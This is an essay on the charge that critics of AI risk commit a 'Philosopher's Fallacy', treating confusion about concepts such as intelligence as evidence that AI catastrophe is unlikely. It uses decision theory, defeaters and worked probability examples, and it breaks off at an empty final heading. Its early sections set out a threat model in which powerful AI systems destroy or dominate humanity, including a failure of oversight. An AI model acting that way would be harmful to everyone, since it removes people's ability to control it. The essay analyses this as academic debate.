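# The Philosopher's Fallacy as a charge in debates about AI risk

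## What the charge says

The Philosopher's Fallacy is the error of treating a conceptual or philosophical confusion as empirical evidence about what exists or what will happen. For example, someone hears the warning that machines may one day outwit humanity, replies that nobody can define intelligence, and concludes that such machines are nothing to fear. He may be right about the definition, since psychologists and philosophers have never settled on one, but the lack of a definition is not evidence about what machines will do. Some people who take the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) seriously accuse their critics of this inference, usually without naming it.

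A conceptual confusion is a fault in a concept or in how people use it, such as vagueness, contradiction, a circular definition, or a meaning that shifts partway through an argument. Empirical evidence is an observation that is more likely if a claim about the world is true than if it is false, or the reverse. For example, a stall on a test flight is evidence about the aircraft. Finding that two of its engineers mean different things by "lift" is usually evidence about the engineers, though it might also be a reason to worry about the aircraft.

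### The forecast that the critics reject

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, put the case for AI risk in two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

"AI Survival Stories" considers an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Together the premises entail that AI systems will destroy humanity, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The paper treats neither premise as certain, and it sorts the ways humanity might survive into four "survival stories". The first premise fails if scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough (a "technical plateau") or if humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). The second fails if powerful systems have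 goals that keep them from destroying humanity ("alignment"), or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals ("oversight").

Cappelen and colleagues raise a difficulty for each story. The recent growth in what AI can do, and the money and talent behind it, are evidence against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each party stands to gain by continuing to develop AI. The goals of powerful systems will probably conflict with human ones, because resources are scarce and people plan to keep AI under control. More powerful systems also need more reliable overseers, and there are limits to how reliable overseers can get. These are all claims about the world that a critic can dispute on the facts.

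They also turn the stories into a way of estimating the probability of doom. At each layer of protection they suppose that the earlier layers have already failed, and ask how likely the next one is to hold. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ stand for those four chances, then

P(doom) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄).

For illustration, if each of the four layers has an even chance of holding, the chance that all four fail is one in sixteen, or about 6%. Anyone who wants a lower figure has to raise at least one layer's chance of holding. So a complaint about the concept of intelligence counts against the forecast only if it gives a reason to do that, most obviously for the first layer.

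Some of the terms in this argument are disputed. "Existential risk" usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Cappelen and colleagues use it for extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy in which AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude the milder case in which AI systems hold political control but let people run their own lives. They call a system "extremely powerful" if it has the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. A system could have those capabilities and never use them that way, so the second premise is not true by definition.

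Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence also come up throughout this debate. AGI is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is a system that far exceeds people in nearly all of them. People disagree about both definitions. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), for instance, objects to definitions of intelligence that do not distinguish real intelligence from mimicry. The writer likens them to a miner's definition of gold as "a yellow metal". The miner announces that he has dug up gold, when it might be pyrite. The writer grants that it may be gold, but says the miner's definition cannot establish that.

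Neither of the two premises contains the word "intelligence", but the argument may still depend on superintelligence, and so fail if that notion makes no sense. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this worry under the heading of a technical plateau. Intelligence covers learning, reasoning, language, creativity and more. If these abilities do not add up to a single quantity, the idea of a series of ever more intelligent machines may not be coherent. Part of their answer is that the danger may not require superintelligence. Millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons, could end up in a destructive contest with people. They borrow the word "supernumerosity" for this route. It avoids the objection to a scale of intelligence that extends beyond the human level, though it still relies on the phrase "human-level", so some objections about definitions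 remain.

### Whose confusion?

The definition of the fallacy leaves open whose confusion is at issue, and there are two ways to read it.

On the first reading, the charge is that a thinker mistakes his own puzzlement for a fact about the world. For example, he cannot see how a computer could want anything, so he concludes that none can. The Freethinker's *The philosopher's curse(s)* (2024), an essay on philosophy in general, comes close to this with the phrase "I think so, therefore it is so". The essay treats this as an occupational habit of philosophers, most of whom, it says, never consider that their conclusions might not be definitive. Daniel Dennett's "philosopher's syndrome", mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity, also fits this reading.

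On the second reading, a thinker finds a confusion, perhaps a real one, in his opponents' concepts and mistakes it for evidence against their forecast. Suppose the gold miner's neighbour overhears the definition, sees that it is hopeless, and declares that the find is pyrite. The neighbour is right about the definition, but he has not examined the metal.

The second reading applies to critics of AI risk. They mostly claim that the other side is confused about intelligence or agency, not that they are puzzled themselves. The charge is that they then draw a conclusion about machines that this confusion does not support. Critics cannot answer the charge by proving that the concept is confused, since their accusers can accept that and still make the charge. Critics have to show either that the confusion does bear on the forecast or that they never argued from one to the other.

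More critics can use the last defence than one might expect. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding (2018) argues that it is not warranted to claim that altruists can expect to do the most good by working on AI. He calls most talk about superintelligence "conceptually confused", which looks like the first half of the fallacy, but he rests part of his case on empirical disagreements. Saying that a claim lacks support is also weaker than saying that the feared event will not happen. Rao makes a similar complaint in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* about the traits that people ascribe to AI, and even allows that his own model of AI may be "philosophical nonsense" of another variety.

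In practice, the two readings can be hard to tell apart. A critic who says that talk of machine goals is incoherent may have found a real contradiction in his opponents' writing, or he may only be describing his own trouble following it, and his argument will often read the same in both cases.

### A charge without a settled name

The term "Philosopher's Fallacy" is not common in the AI debate, and people who make the charge mostly make it in plain words. In October 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell made it against Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell wrote, "In a single stroke, all concerns about superintelligence are wiped away." He had no specific label for the mistake, but counted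 Kelly's argument among several "forms of denial".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, make the same point in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that a person caught in a forest fire burns whether or not he understands the chemistry. They prefer to use "intelligence" as a label for whatever it is about human brains that lets humans, and not chimpanzees, build particle accelerators. People have observed this ability but do not yet understand it well. Because Yudkowsky and Soares use the word for capabilities, however those are produced, their predictions about a machine stay the same even if a critic refuses to call it intelligent.

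An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum comes closer to naming the charge. Under the essay *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a reader worried that the author was having a "semantic" debate while the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body, was trying to have a "substantive" one. The author answered that semantics is substantive, because whether present systems can plan and create as people do is exactly what one needs to know to forecast AGI. He has a point. The same sentence can raise a question about the meaning of "AGI" and a question about what present systems lack, and only the first is merely verbal. He was also not inferring safety from a definition, since he added that all this is largely separate from the question of when AI will be able to destroy humanity, which he thought it already could.

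Other writers have accused critics of AI risk of different fallacies. In *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy introduce the term "negative anthropocentricism" for what they consider a common mistake in sceptical arguments. They also discuss the "typical mind fallacy", the assumption that other minds work like one's own. Someone who commits that fallacy is wrong about what the machine would be like, whereas someone who says that intelligence has no definition need not have imagined the machine at all.

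The label gives some reason for caution. *On the Informal Fallacies*, a web page that collects one-off examples, remarks that some authors strengthen their case by coining a fallacy for their opponents to have committed. Such a name can make a disputed judgement look like a textbook error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who study argument commonly distinguish formal fallacies, which one can spot from the form of an argument alone, from informal ones. The Philosopher's Fallacy would be informal, so showing that someone has committed it requires looking at what the confusion is about and what the critic concludes from it.

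### James and Dewey

Two older expressions sound like "Philosopher's Fallacy" but mean other things. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James defined the "psychologist's fallacy" as the psychologist's "confusion of his own standpoint with that of the mental fact" he is reporting. A psychologist studies a thought from outside and knows both the thought and its object, so he easily assumes that the person having the thought knows the object in the same way. When a small child hears thunder, for example, the psychologist knows that the noise comes from an electrical discharge miles away, and he may write as though that distance were part of what the child hears.

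James described another variety, in which the psychologist assumes that a mental state is aware of itself just as he is aware of it. *Beyond the three snares* (2017), an article in *New Ideas in Psychology*, counts this as a separate snare. Later writers have often used "the psychologist's fallacy" to mean reading one's own mind into somebody else's, which is close to the typical mind fallacy. Every version is a mistake in describing a mind, not an argument from a faulty concept to a prediction.

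A different passage in the same chapter is much closer to the charge against the AI critics. Discussing how language misleads psychologists, James noted that empiricist writers like to warn that once people have a word for a group of phenomena, they suppose some entity lies behind it. He added that the lack of a word just as often produces the opposite error, and people are "prone to suppose that no entity can be there". The man who says that nobody can define intelligence makes nearly the same inference, but from a missing definition instead of a missing word. The fit is not exact, because James had in mind feelings that go unnoticed because they have no name, and everybody uses the word "intelligence". His remark is also awkward for both sides of the AI debate, because the critics can reply with the empiricists' warning that people suppose superintelligence exists because they have a word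 for it.

John Dewey wrote of a "philosophic fallacy" in *Experience and Nature* (1925). *Experience and Philosophic Method*, an alternative text of the book's opening chapter, explains the underlying mistake. The philosopher's business is reflection, and so he is "prone to take the outcome of reflection for something antecedent". He analyses a thing, then believes that the products of his analysis were what the thing really was all along. Dewey's example is a philosopher who looks at a chair and says that he actually experiences only a certain colour in this light and a certain shape from this angle. Dewey replies that a man who means to sit down experiences a chair, along with the room it stands in and perhaps what he paid for it. The bare colour and shape appear only after specialised analysis. Teachers of Dewey do not all use the label for quite the same thing. *Lecture Supplement on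 Dewey's Experience and Nature*, a set of university course notes, identifies the "peculiarly philosophical fallacy" as selective emphasis, by which earlier philosophers made too much of either experience or nature.

Dewey's philosopher and the AI critic both draw a conclusion about the world from the result of an analysis. The philosopher thinks his analysis has succeeded and treats its product as something already in the world, while the critic finds that an analysis has failed and concludes that something will not happen. Dewey's remedy suits the AI case better than his diagnosis does. He holds that to settle any question, one must find the answer in something one can point to. No one can point to a catastrophe that has not happened, so a follower of Dewey would have to rely on existing machines and their observable behavior.

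## When a fault in a concept bears on a forecast

One can write the inference behind the charge in three lines, where C stands for whichever concept the critic attacks:

1. The case for AI risk relies on the concept C.
2. C is confused.
3. So the feared event is unlikely.

Line 3 does not follow from lines 1 and 2, because they are about an argument and the words in it, while line 3 is about what will happen. Suppose a villager warns that the dam above the village will burst because the river spirits are angry. His neighbours can't make sense of angry river spirits, so they are right to give his argument no weight. But they have learned nothing about the dam, which may be cracked.

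An argument that uses a confused concept may still have value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, ask whether a theory is adequate for its purpose, which is a weaker demand than being correct. Newtonian mechanics is incorrect, but it is adequate for many calculations, though not for the orbits of electrons. Similarly, a poorly defined concept can be adequate for some judgements, as when a doctor who cannot define "health" can still see that a patient is dying.

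A concept weakens an argument more when its meaning shifts partway through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies gives a stock example, an argument that death is happiness, which uses "the end of life" first to mean the moment when life stops and then to mean life's purpose. Someone would make the same mistake about AI if they used "intelligent" to mean "good at exams" when arguing that machines will soon be intelligent, and "good at getting its way" when arguing that intelligent machines are dangerous.

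A critic could repair the three-line inference by adding a premise. He might add that the feared event is unlikely unless someone has a good argument for it, and that every argument for it relies on C. Or he might add that if dangerous AI were on its way, C would probably be clear by now. This resembles an inference that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* takes from the computer scientist Robert Moore: a man concludes that he has no sister, because if he had one he would know. The critic's version is that engineers who are close to building something can usually say what it is, so a field that is still arguing about its goal is probably a long way from reaching it. (If C is contradictory, and not merely vague, the case is different again.)

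People often leave such premises unstated, so the form of an inference alone doesn't show that someone has committed the fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerald Massey made the more general objection in 1981 that an argument that fits an invalid form may also fit a valid one. Anyone making the charge should therefore ask the critic what else he is assuming.

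### Undercutting and rebutting

Losing a reason to believe something is different from gaining a reason to disbelieve it. The philosopher John Pollock gave the standard account of this difference for defeasible reasons, which support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so new information can overturn them. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, calls this information a "defeater" and recognises two kinds. If P is a defeasible reason for Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason to deny Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between P and Q, that is, to doubt that P would be true only if Q were.

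His example is an object that looks red. If someone learns that red lights are shining on it, they can no longer tell its colour from how it looks. But they have no reason to think it is some other colour, since red things also look red in red light. If a trustworthy friend who has seen it in daylight says it is white, the friend's testimony is a rebutting defeater.

Finding that C is confused is normally like learning about the red lights. It gives us reason to doubt that people's arguments support the forecast of catastrophe, but no reason to think the forecast is false. Someone who commits the Philosopher's Fallacy mistakes an undercutting defeater for a rebutting one.

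Pollock's defeaters apply only to reasons that fall short of entailment, as *Justification and Defeat* makes explicit. In the case for AI risk that Cappelen and colleagues discuss, the two premises entail the conclusion, so defeaters do not apply to that step. People support each premise, though, with evidence that does not entail it, such as the recent growth in what AI can do, and a confusion can undercut that evidence. If a key term changes meaning between the premises, however, they do not entail the conclusion.

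Philosophers disagree about how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutting defeater has force only when combined with a belief about what one's original belief is based on. If he is right, proving that the concept of intelligence is confused should unsettle only people who think their fear rests on that concept. Casullo (2016) rejects Sturgeon's view and defends Pollock in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* adds a third kind of defeater, the "no reason defeater", which concerns beliefs that need a reason and lack one. This kind may describe some critics' complaint better, but it still doesn't support the opposite belief.

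Defeat can also be partial. Pollock had earlier treated defeaters as all-or-nothing, but in this paper he accepts that a defeater too weak to defeat an inference outright may still weaken its conclusion. A critic who is fairly sure, but not certain, that a concept is beyond repair then has to ask how much the forecast should change.

### A worked example

Suppose that someone's credence in an AI catastrophe, leaving aside the argument that uses C, is 2%. The figure is only for illustration. He then hears the argument and judges that it has a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning that the considerations in it are ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as they are if it is not. To update, he multiplies his starting odds by the likelihood ratio:

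(2/98) × 10 = 20/98, which is a probability of 20/118, or about 17%.

Now a critic convinces him that C is hopelessly confused and the argument certainly worthless. A worthless argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so his credence goes back to 2%. It goes no lower, however confused C is, because he has only undone the increase he made because of the argument.

If he thinks it only 80% likely that the argument is worthless, he can use a formula that Ord and colleagues set out. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

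P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not-A) P(not-A) = (0.17 × 0.2) + (0.02 × 0.8) ≈ 0.05.

His credence is about 5%, well below 17% but still more than double what it was before he heard the argument.

Ord and colleagues devised the formula for the opposite situation, in which an expert report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. In both cases, doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards what one would have believed without it.

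To get below 2%, the critic has to treat the fault itself as evidence, which requires the fault to be more likely in a world where AI is safe than in one heading for catastrophe. Suppose people's concept of intelligence would be confused in 80% of safe worlds and 40% of worlds heading for catastrophe. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and with the original argument discarded, the odds of catastrophe are (2/98) × 0.5 = 1/98, or about 1%.

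Critics seldom mention that if an unclear concept lowers the probability of catastrophe, a clear one must raise it. On the same figures, a clear concept would turn up in 20% of safe worlds and 60% of catastrophic ones, a likelihood ratio of 3, so finding that "intelligence" was well defined should have raised credence in catastrophe from 2% to about 6%. A critic who would not have raised their estimate on finding a good definition has no grounds to lower it for lack of one. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, uses probabilities in a similar way to test a rule he finds in sceptical writing, which holds that a machine's behaviour is no evidence of its mental abilities unless there is a theoretical reason to expect them. He argues that under this rule, failing a test would absurdly count as evidence that the machine has the theoretical feature that was supposed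 to make such abilities credible.

The point about engineers gives some support to a ratio of 0.5. But in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the idea that machines could design ever more intelligent machines, Chalmers (2010) points out that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought. He also lists machine learning and artificial evolution among the routes to AI, and neither requires anyone to define intelligence. Psychologists would probably be arguing about its definition whether or not a catastrophe was coming. The ratio may therefore be close to 1 for "intelligence", though it could be lower for a concept that engineers have to get right before they can build anything.

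The calculation rests on several assumptions. The 2% must be estimated without the argument, or the argument is counted twice. A worthless argument must be uninformative, not a sign that its authors had nothing better to offer. (If the villager had seen cracks in the dam, he would probably have mentioned them.) The 80% must reflect everything he knows, including the argument. Ord and colleagues warn that the chance of disaster if an argument is unsound is usually even harder to estimate than the chance that it is unsound.

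Suppose there is a second argument, with a likelihood ratio of 5, that doesn't use C. Together the two arguments give odds of (2/98) × 10 × 5 = 100/98, or about 51%. If the argument from C then turns out to be worthless, credence drops to about 9%, not to 2%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the arguments are independent: once we know whether a catastrophe is coming, the evidence behind one gives us no information about the evidence behind the other. The argument from "supernumerosity", that millions of roughly human-level systems could be dangerous, may only partly meet this condition, because it draws on some of the same evidence about progress in AI. Pollock would object to multiplying the ratios, since he denies that two arguments can justify a conclusion more strongly than either does alone. But he would agree that the second argument still supports the conclusion if the first fails.

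### The starting credence and the burden of proof

The critic has a good reply. He can say he claimed only that the sole argument for catastrophe fails, and that without that argument his estimate returns to 2%, or to one in a million, which is what he meant by "unlikely". He never claimed to have evidence against catastrophe, and he doesn't need any to call it unlikely, just as nobody needs evidence against angry river spirits to think them unlikely.

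As logic this is sound, if there really is no other argument. It supplies the first of the missing premises, and someone who reasons this way has not committed the Philosopher's Fallacy. But his conclusion now depends on the starting credence, and the confusion in C says nothing about what that should be. The same steps give very different results from different starting points:

| Starting credence | With the argument | Argument 80% likely to be worthless | Argument certainly worthless | Worthless, and the fault has a ratio of 0.5 |
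|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 17% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 71% | 30% | 20% | 11% |

Someone who starts with a 20% estimate of the risk can accept the critic's whole analysis and still be frightened. This fits a view of fallacies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, in which an argument's strength depends partly on how much its audience already believed the conclusion.

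Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, addresses the common reaction that forecasts of world-changing AI are too wild to believe without exceptional evidence. He treats the burden of proof as a starting probability and shows that there are several ways to set one. If any century is as likely as another to be the most important in history, the chance that ours is the one is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, or below one in ten million if civilisation lasts for billions of years. But one report put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, based only on how long people had been trying to build it, and with how many researchers and how much computing power.

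None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe, and deriving one from the AGI estimates would require multiplying them by the chance that AGI leads to disaster. Karnofsky also discloses that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that produced the report. Still, the estimates vary enough to show that "it's unlikely until somebody proves otherwise" is a substantial claim about the world, which a critic has to defend.

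The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the burden of proof should fall more heavily on the critics. He starts from the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison from Heather Douglas to show that the burden of proof depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. For AI, he suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as what he calls a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk to the species.

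A credence of 2% is 200,000 times higher than that, so by Price's standard the critic can win the argument about C without showing that the danger is small enough to neglect. But Price's principle is about what people should take seriously, not how probable a catastrophe is, so a critic may accept it and keep his 2%. He may also object that it would make people take seriously any story with enough deaths in it, a problem called "Pascal's mugging". Price considers the objection reasonable but thinks it does not apply here, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That will not satisfy a critic who thinks those probabilities come from a conceptual confusion.

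Asserting something also creates a burden to defend it. In pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it if asked, and evading this burden counts as a fallacy. A critic who says only that the argument from C has failed to persuade him has to defend only his objection to C, but if he tells the public that the event is unlikely, he must also defend that forecast.

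### If the hypothesis is meaningless

Some critics, such as Rao, go further and dismiss such talk as nonsense. On this view, the sentence "A superintelligence will destroy humanity" cannot be true or false. If that is right, the sentence has no probability, and asking for its likelihood ratio is pointless.

But if the sentence is meaningless, the critic cannot say that the event is unlikely either, because a sentence without content has no probability. Its denial is also meaningless, so "No superintelligence will destroy humanity" offers no reassurance. The claim that the sentence is meaningless is stronger than the claim that it is confused, and for that reason it supports line 3 even less.

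A fault in the concept of superintelligence would rule out the danger only if every description of the danger were meaningless. That is hard to believe of a sentence such as "By 2100, computer systems will have killed nearly everyone." The sentence may well be false, and "killed" is somewhat vague, but people understand what would have to happen for it to be true. A critic who says that talk of superintelligence is meaningless has given no reason to assign that sentence any particular probability.

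He may also be wrong that the hypothesis is meaningless. Ord and colleagues note that a report declaring a disaster impossible has shown only that it is impossible if the report's argument is sound. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and they treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. The estimate is for biomedical papers, but there is little reason to expect arguments about the limits of meaning to be more reliable. Someone who is 90% sure that a hypothesis is meaningless still needs an opinion about what follows if it is meaningful.

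This dispute is easy to confuse with a milder one about whether anyone can know the probability. Price answers the milder complaint by noting that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested estimates drawn from expert judgement, since doing nothing is also a choice. That is a fair answer to someone who says the probability is unknown, but someone who says there is no claim to assign a probability to needs to see the claim restated in other words.

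### The restatement test

The restatement test checks whether a fault in a concept bears on a forecast. One describes the feared event without the disputed word and asks whether the objection still applies. If it does, it may be an objection to the forecast; otherwise, it was an objection to the word.

Chalmers carries out something close to this test. His main argument is that there will be machines more intelligent than any human, and that these will lead to superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent still. He concedes that if intelligence is not a real property that one can compare between systems, this "does not even make sense". He then rebuilds the argument, replacing intelligence with some specific ability G, such as programming. He makes three assumptions: increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G; people can create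 a system with more G than they have themselves; and large enough increases in G bring increases in some other ability H that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. It follows that G and H will both grow far beyond human levels, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it.

For example, if the first machine has 1.1 times the human level of G, and each machine builds a successor with at least 1.1 times its own, the 49th machine has more than 100 times the human level. The objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence does not affect this argument, but diminishing returns would. Chalmers grants that a 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain and then to one of 2.5%. If the gains kept halving, G would never rise much more than a fifth above the human level. This objection is about how machines improve, so it still applies when the argument is stated in terms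 of G instead of intelligence.

Karnofsky's definition of his subject has a similar effect. He forecasts systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. People can dispute whether such systems will arrive, or whether they would be dangerous, without deciding what intelligence is.

Passing the test does not make the restated event probable, and the restatement may even weaken the case for it. In people, many mental abilities tend to go together, so when someone calls a machine "intelligent" because it programs well, it is natural to expect it to plan and persuade well too. Without the word, that expectation needs its own evidence. Chalmers likewise says that which abilities rise together is a substantive question, and that abilities that go together in humans may not do so in machines. A critic who began by attacking the concept of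 intelligence may therefore have a good factual point about these correlations. If that point lowered the argument's likelihood ratio from 10 to 3, credence would fall from 17% to about 6%.

The disputed concept can also return under another name. "Capable" and "powerful" may have the same problems as "intelligent", and a critic can fairly object that G is undefined until someone says how to measure it. The critic may then ask for the claim to be restated again, in terms of what the machines would do and what would happen to people as a result. Sometimes nobody can do this. Someone who warns that AI will "surpass us" but cannot describe any event that would count as surpassing us has not yet made a forecast, so the critic has nothing to judge likely or unlikely.

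## Similar errors and hard cases

Several better-known errors also involve drawing a conclusion about the world from a fault in someone's thinking. People who accuse critics of AI risk of the Philosopher's Fallacy are often describing one of these errors instead.

### Five neighbouring errors

The argument from fallacy takes a bad argument as proof that its conclusion is false. For example, a marker might find a mistake in a student's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers and conclude that there are only finitely many. This error can start from any flaw in the argument, including a slip in arithmetic, whereas the Philosopher's Fallacy starts from a fault in a concept. The Philosopher's Fallacy also doesn't have to respond to an argument. Someone could dismiss a danger because the word for it is muddled, before anyone had argued that the danger was real.

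The continuum fallacy is rejecting a claim because it is vague. In Norse myth, the trickster Loki bet his head against a dwarf and lost. When the dwarf came to collect, Loki told him he could have the head but no part of the neck. Nobody could agree where the neck began, so Loki kept both, although nobody doubted that he had a head. In *Vagueness*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1923) discusses the similar puzzle of a man who loses his hairs one at a time. No single hair makes the difference between bald and not bald, but some men are certainly bald and others certainly are not.

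The Philosopher's Fallacy covers more faults than the continuum fallacy does, because vagueness is only one of the faults a concept can have. But someone can commit the continuum fallacy without forecasting anything, for example by denying that heads differ from necks. A critic commits both by arguing that no sharp line separates intelligent machines from unintelligent ones, and so no machine will ever be intelligent enough to be dangerous.

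Bertrand Russell claimed that a vague belief is more likely to be true than a precise one, because more facts would make it true. Someone who believes that a man is tall is more likely to be right than someone who believes that he is between 6 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in. If Russell is right, a critic who complains that a forecast of disaster is vague has given a reason to think it more probable. But the advantage in his example seems to come from the breadth of the claim rather than its vagueness, since "over six feet" has a sharp boundary and is also more likely to be true than the one-inch range. Timothy Williamson has accused Russell of confusing vagueness with generality, though *Russell's Leibnizian Concept of Vagueness* defends him. Even if the objection holds, vagueness doesn't make a forecast less likely to be true. A vague forecast may be less useful, as Russell agreed, and harder to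 prove wrong, which critics can fairly hold against it.

Daniel Dennett used the phrase "philosopher's syndrome" for mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. He applied it to a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room but knows every physical fact about colour vision. Most people find it obvious that she would learn something new when she first saw red, and Jackson concluded that there is more to know than the physical facts. Dennett replied that people with this intuition have only imagined her knowing a great deal, which is much easier than imagining her knowing everything. In his version, Mary's captors try to trick her with a blue banana, and she recognises the trick because she has already worked out how her nervous system would respond to each colour.

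Someone with the syndrome concludes that a thing is impossible or necessary, while the Philosopher's Fallacy usually ends in a claim about what is likely. People can also fail to imagine something even when the concept is clear. In an essay on AI, Dennett says that Hobbes and Leibniz would never have wondered about the limits of a million tiny gears spinning millions of times a second. The idea contains no contradiction, but they would have had no way to take it seriously. He thinks a sense of silliness holds philosophers back as much as logic does.

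The physicist E. T. Jaynes named the "mind projection fallacy", the error of mistaking something in one's own mind for a feature of the world. His *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) describes two forms. People may take what they have imagined for a real property of nature, as when they put a god in charge of the weather. Or they may take their own ignorance for indecision in nature, as when they don't know what caused an event and declare that it had no cause. Yudkowsky's *Mind Projection Fallacy* (2008) applies the term more widely, to old magazine covers on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably thought of attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, and so never asked whether a creature with a different evolutionary history would notice it.

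The mind projection fallacy is the error of attributing a feature of one's own mind to the thing one is thinking about. A critic who says that machines are harmless because intelligence is undefined has not said that the machines themselves are undefined. If he did, he would be committing what Bertrand Russell called the "fallacy of verbalism", which is to mistake the properties of words for the properties of things. Russell held that only representations can be vague. A smudged photograph, for example, might equally well show Brown or Jones, but the vagueness is in the photograph.

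One of Jaynes's examples also shows what is wrong with the argument from fallacy. In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, Jaynes (1989) recalls that teachers introduced the quantum statistics of identical particles by saying that because we cannot tell the particles apart, they behave differently than they would if we could. He objected that this gives human ignorance power over nature. The teachers' argument is bad, but experiments have repeatedly confirmed that identical particles behave as quantum statistics predicts, so a student who rejected the physics because of this argument would have been wrong.

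The most recent of these names, the safe uncertainty fallacy, comes from the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Someone commits it when he says that a situation is completely uncertain, so it will be fine. Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that "we should take the plunge". Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, and few people would find that comforting. A person can therefore commit this fallacy with perfectly clear concepts, since people in the example understand what a starship is but don't know what this one will do.

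Alexander considers three readings of Cowen's argument. The first is that things rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either unless someone has a strong argument that it will. Alexander replies that this depends on what one counts. None of about a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, but he can also list a dozen or so cases in which, as he tells it, a more intelligent successor species wiped out its predecessor. The second reading is that extinction is one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1% chance. But the hundred may not be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by thinking up more of them. The third is that we should treat anything unproven as having no chance of happening, which Alexander compares to the early assurances that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people.

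His own rule has a similar problem. He says that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%. But "the ship will destroy us", "the ship will fly past" and "the ship will land in peace" cannot each have a probability of 50%, because at most one of them can be true. As with the hundred futures, the probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

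Cowen's passage also contains a better argument than the one Alexander attacks. Cowen says that destruction is easier to describe than all the ways a society might hold together, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to become pessimists. If he is right, this is a reason to distrust how they reached their pessimism (an undercutting defeater), and it doesn't rely on inferring safety from uncertainty, but it leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. Alexander, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, complains that Cowen calls it only a "distant possibility", which could mean almost any number.

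The error attributed to critics of AI risk is most often, in substance, the argument from fallacy. Critics are usually answering something written, and they conclude that the danger is remote because a concept in the text is incoherent, much as the marker reasoned about the primes. If they complain only that intelligence has no sharp boundary, they may also be committing the continuum fallacy, and if they stress how little anyone knows, the safe uncertainty fallacy is a closer match. The term "Philosopher's Fallacy" is most useful against a critic who treats the confusion as evidence in itself, for instance by arguing that nobody could ever build something that people describe so badly.

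People who make the charge can make the same mistake in reverse by treating a bad argument for safety as proof of danger. The philosopher William Lycan also uses the name "fallacy fallacy" for calling a view fallacious without showing an error in the reasoning behind it. Someone who makes the charge by quoting a critic's remark about definitions, without checking what the critic inferred from it, does roughly this.

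### Disease and motion

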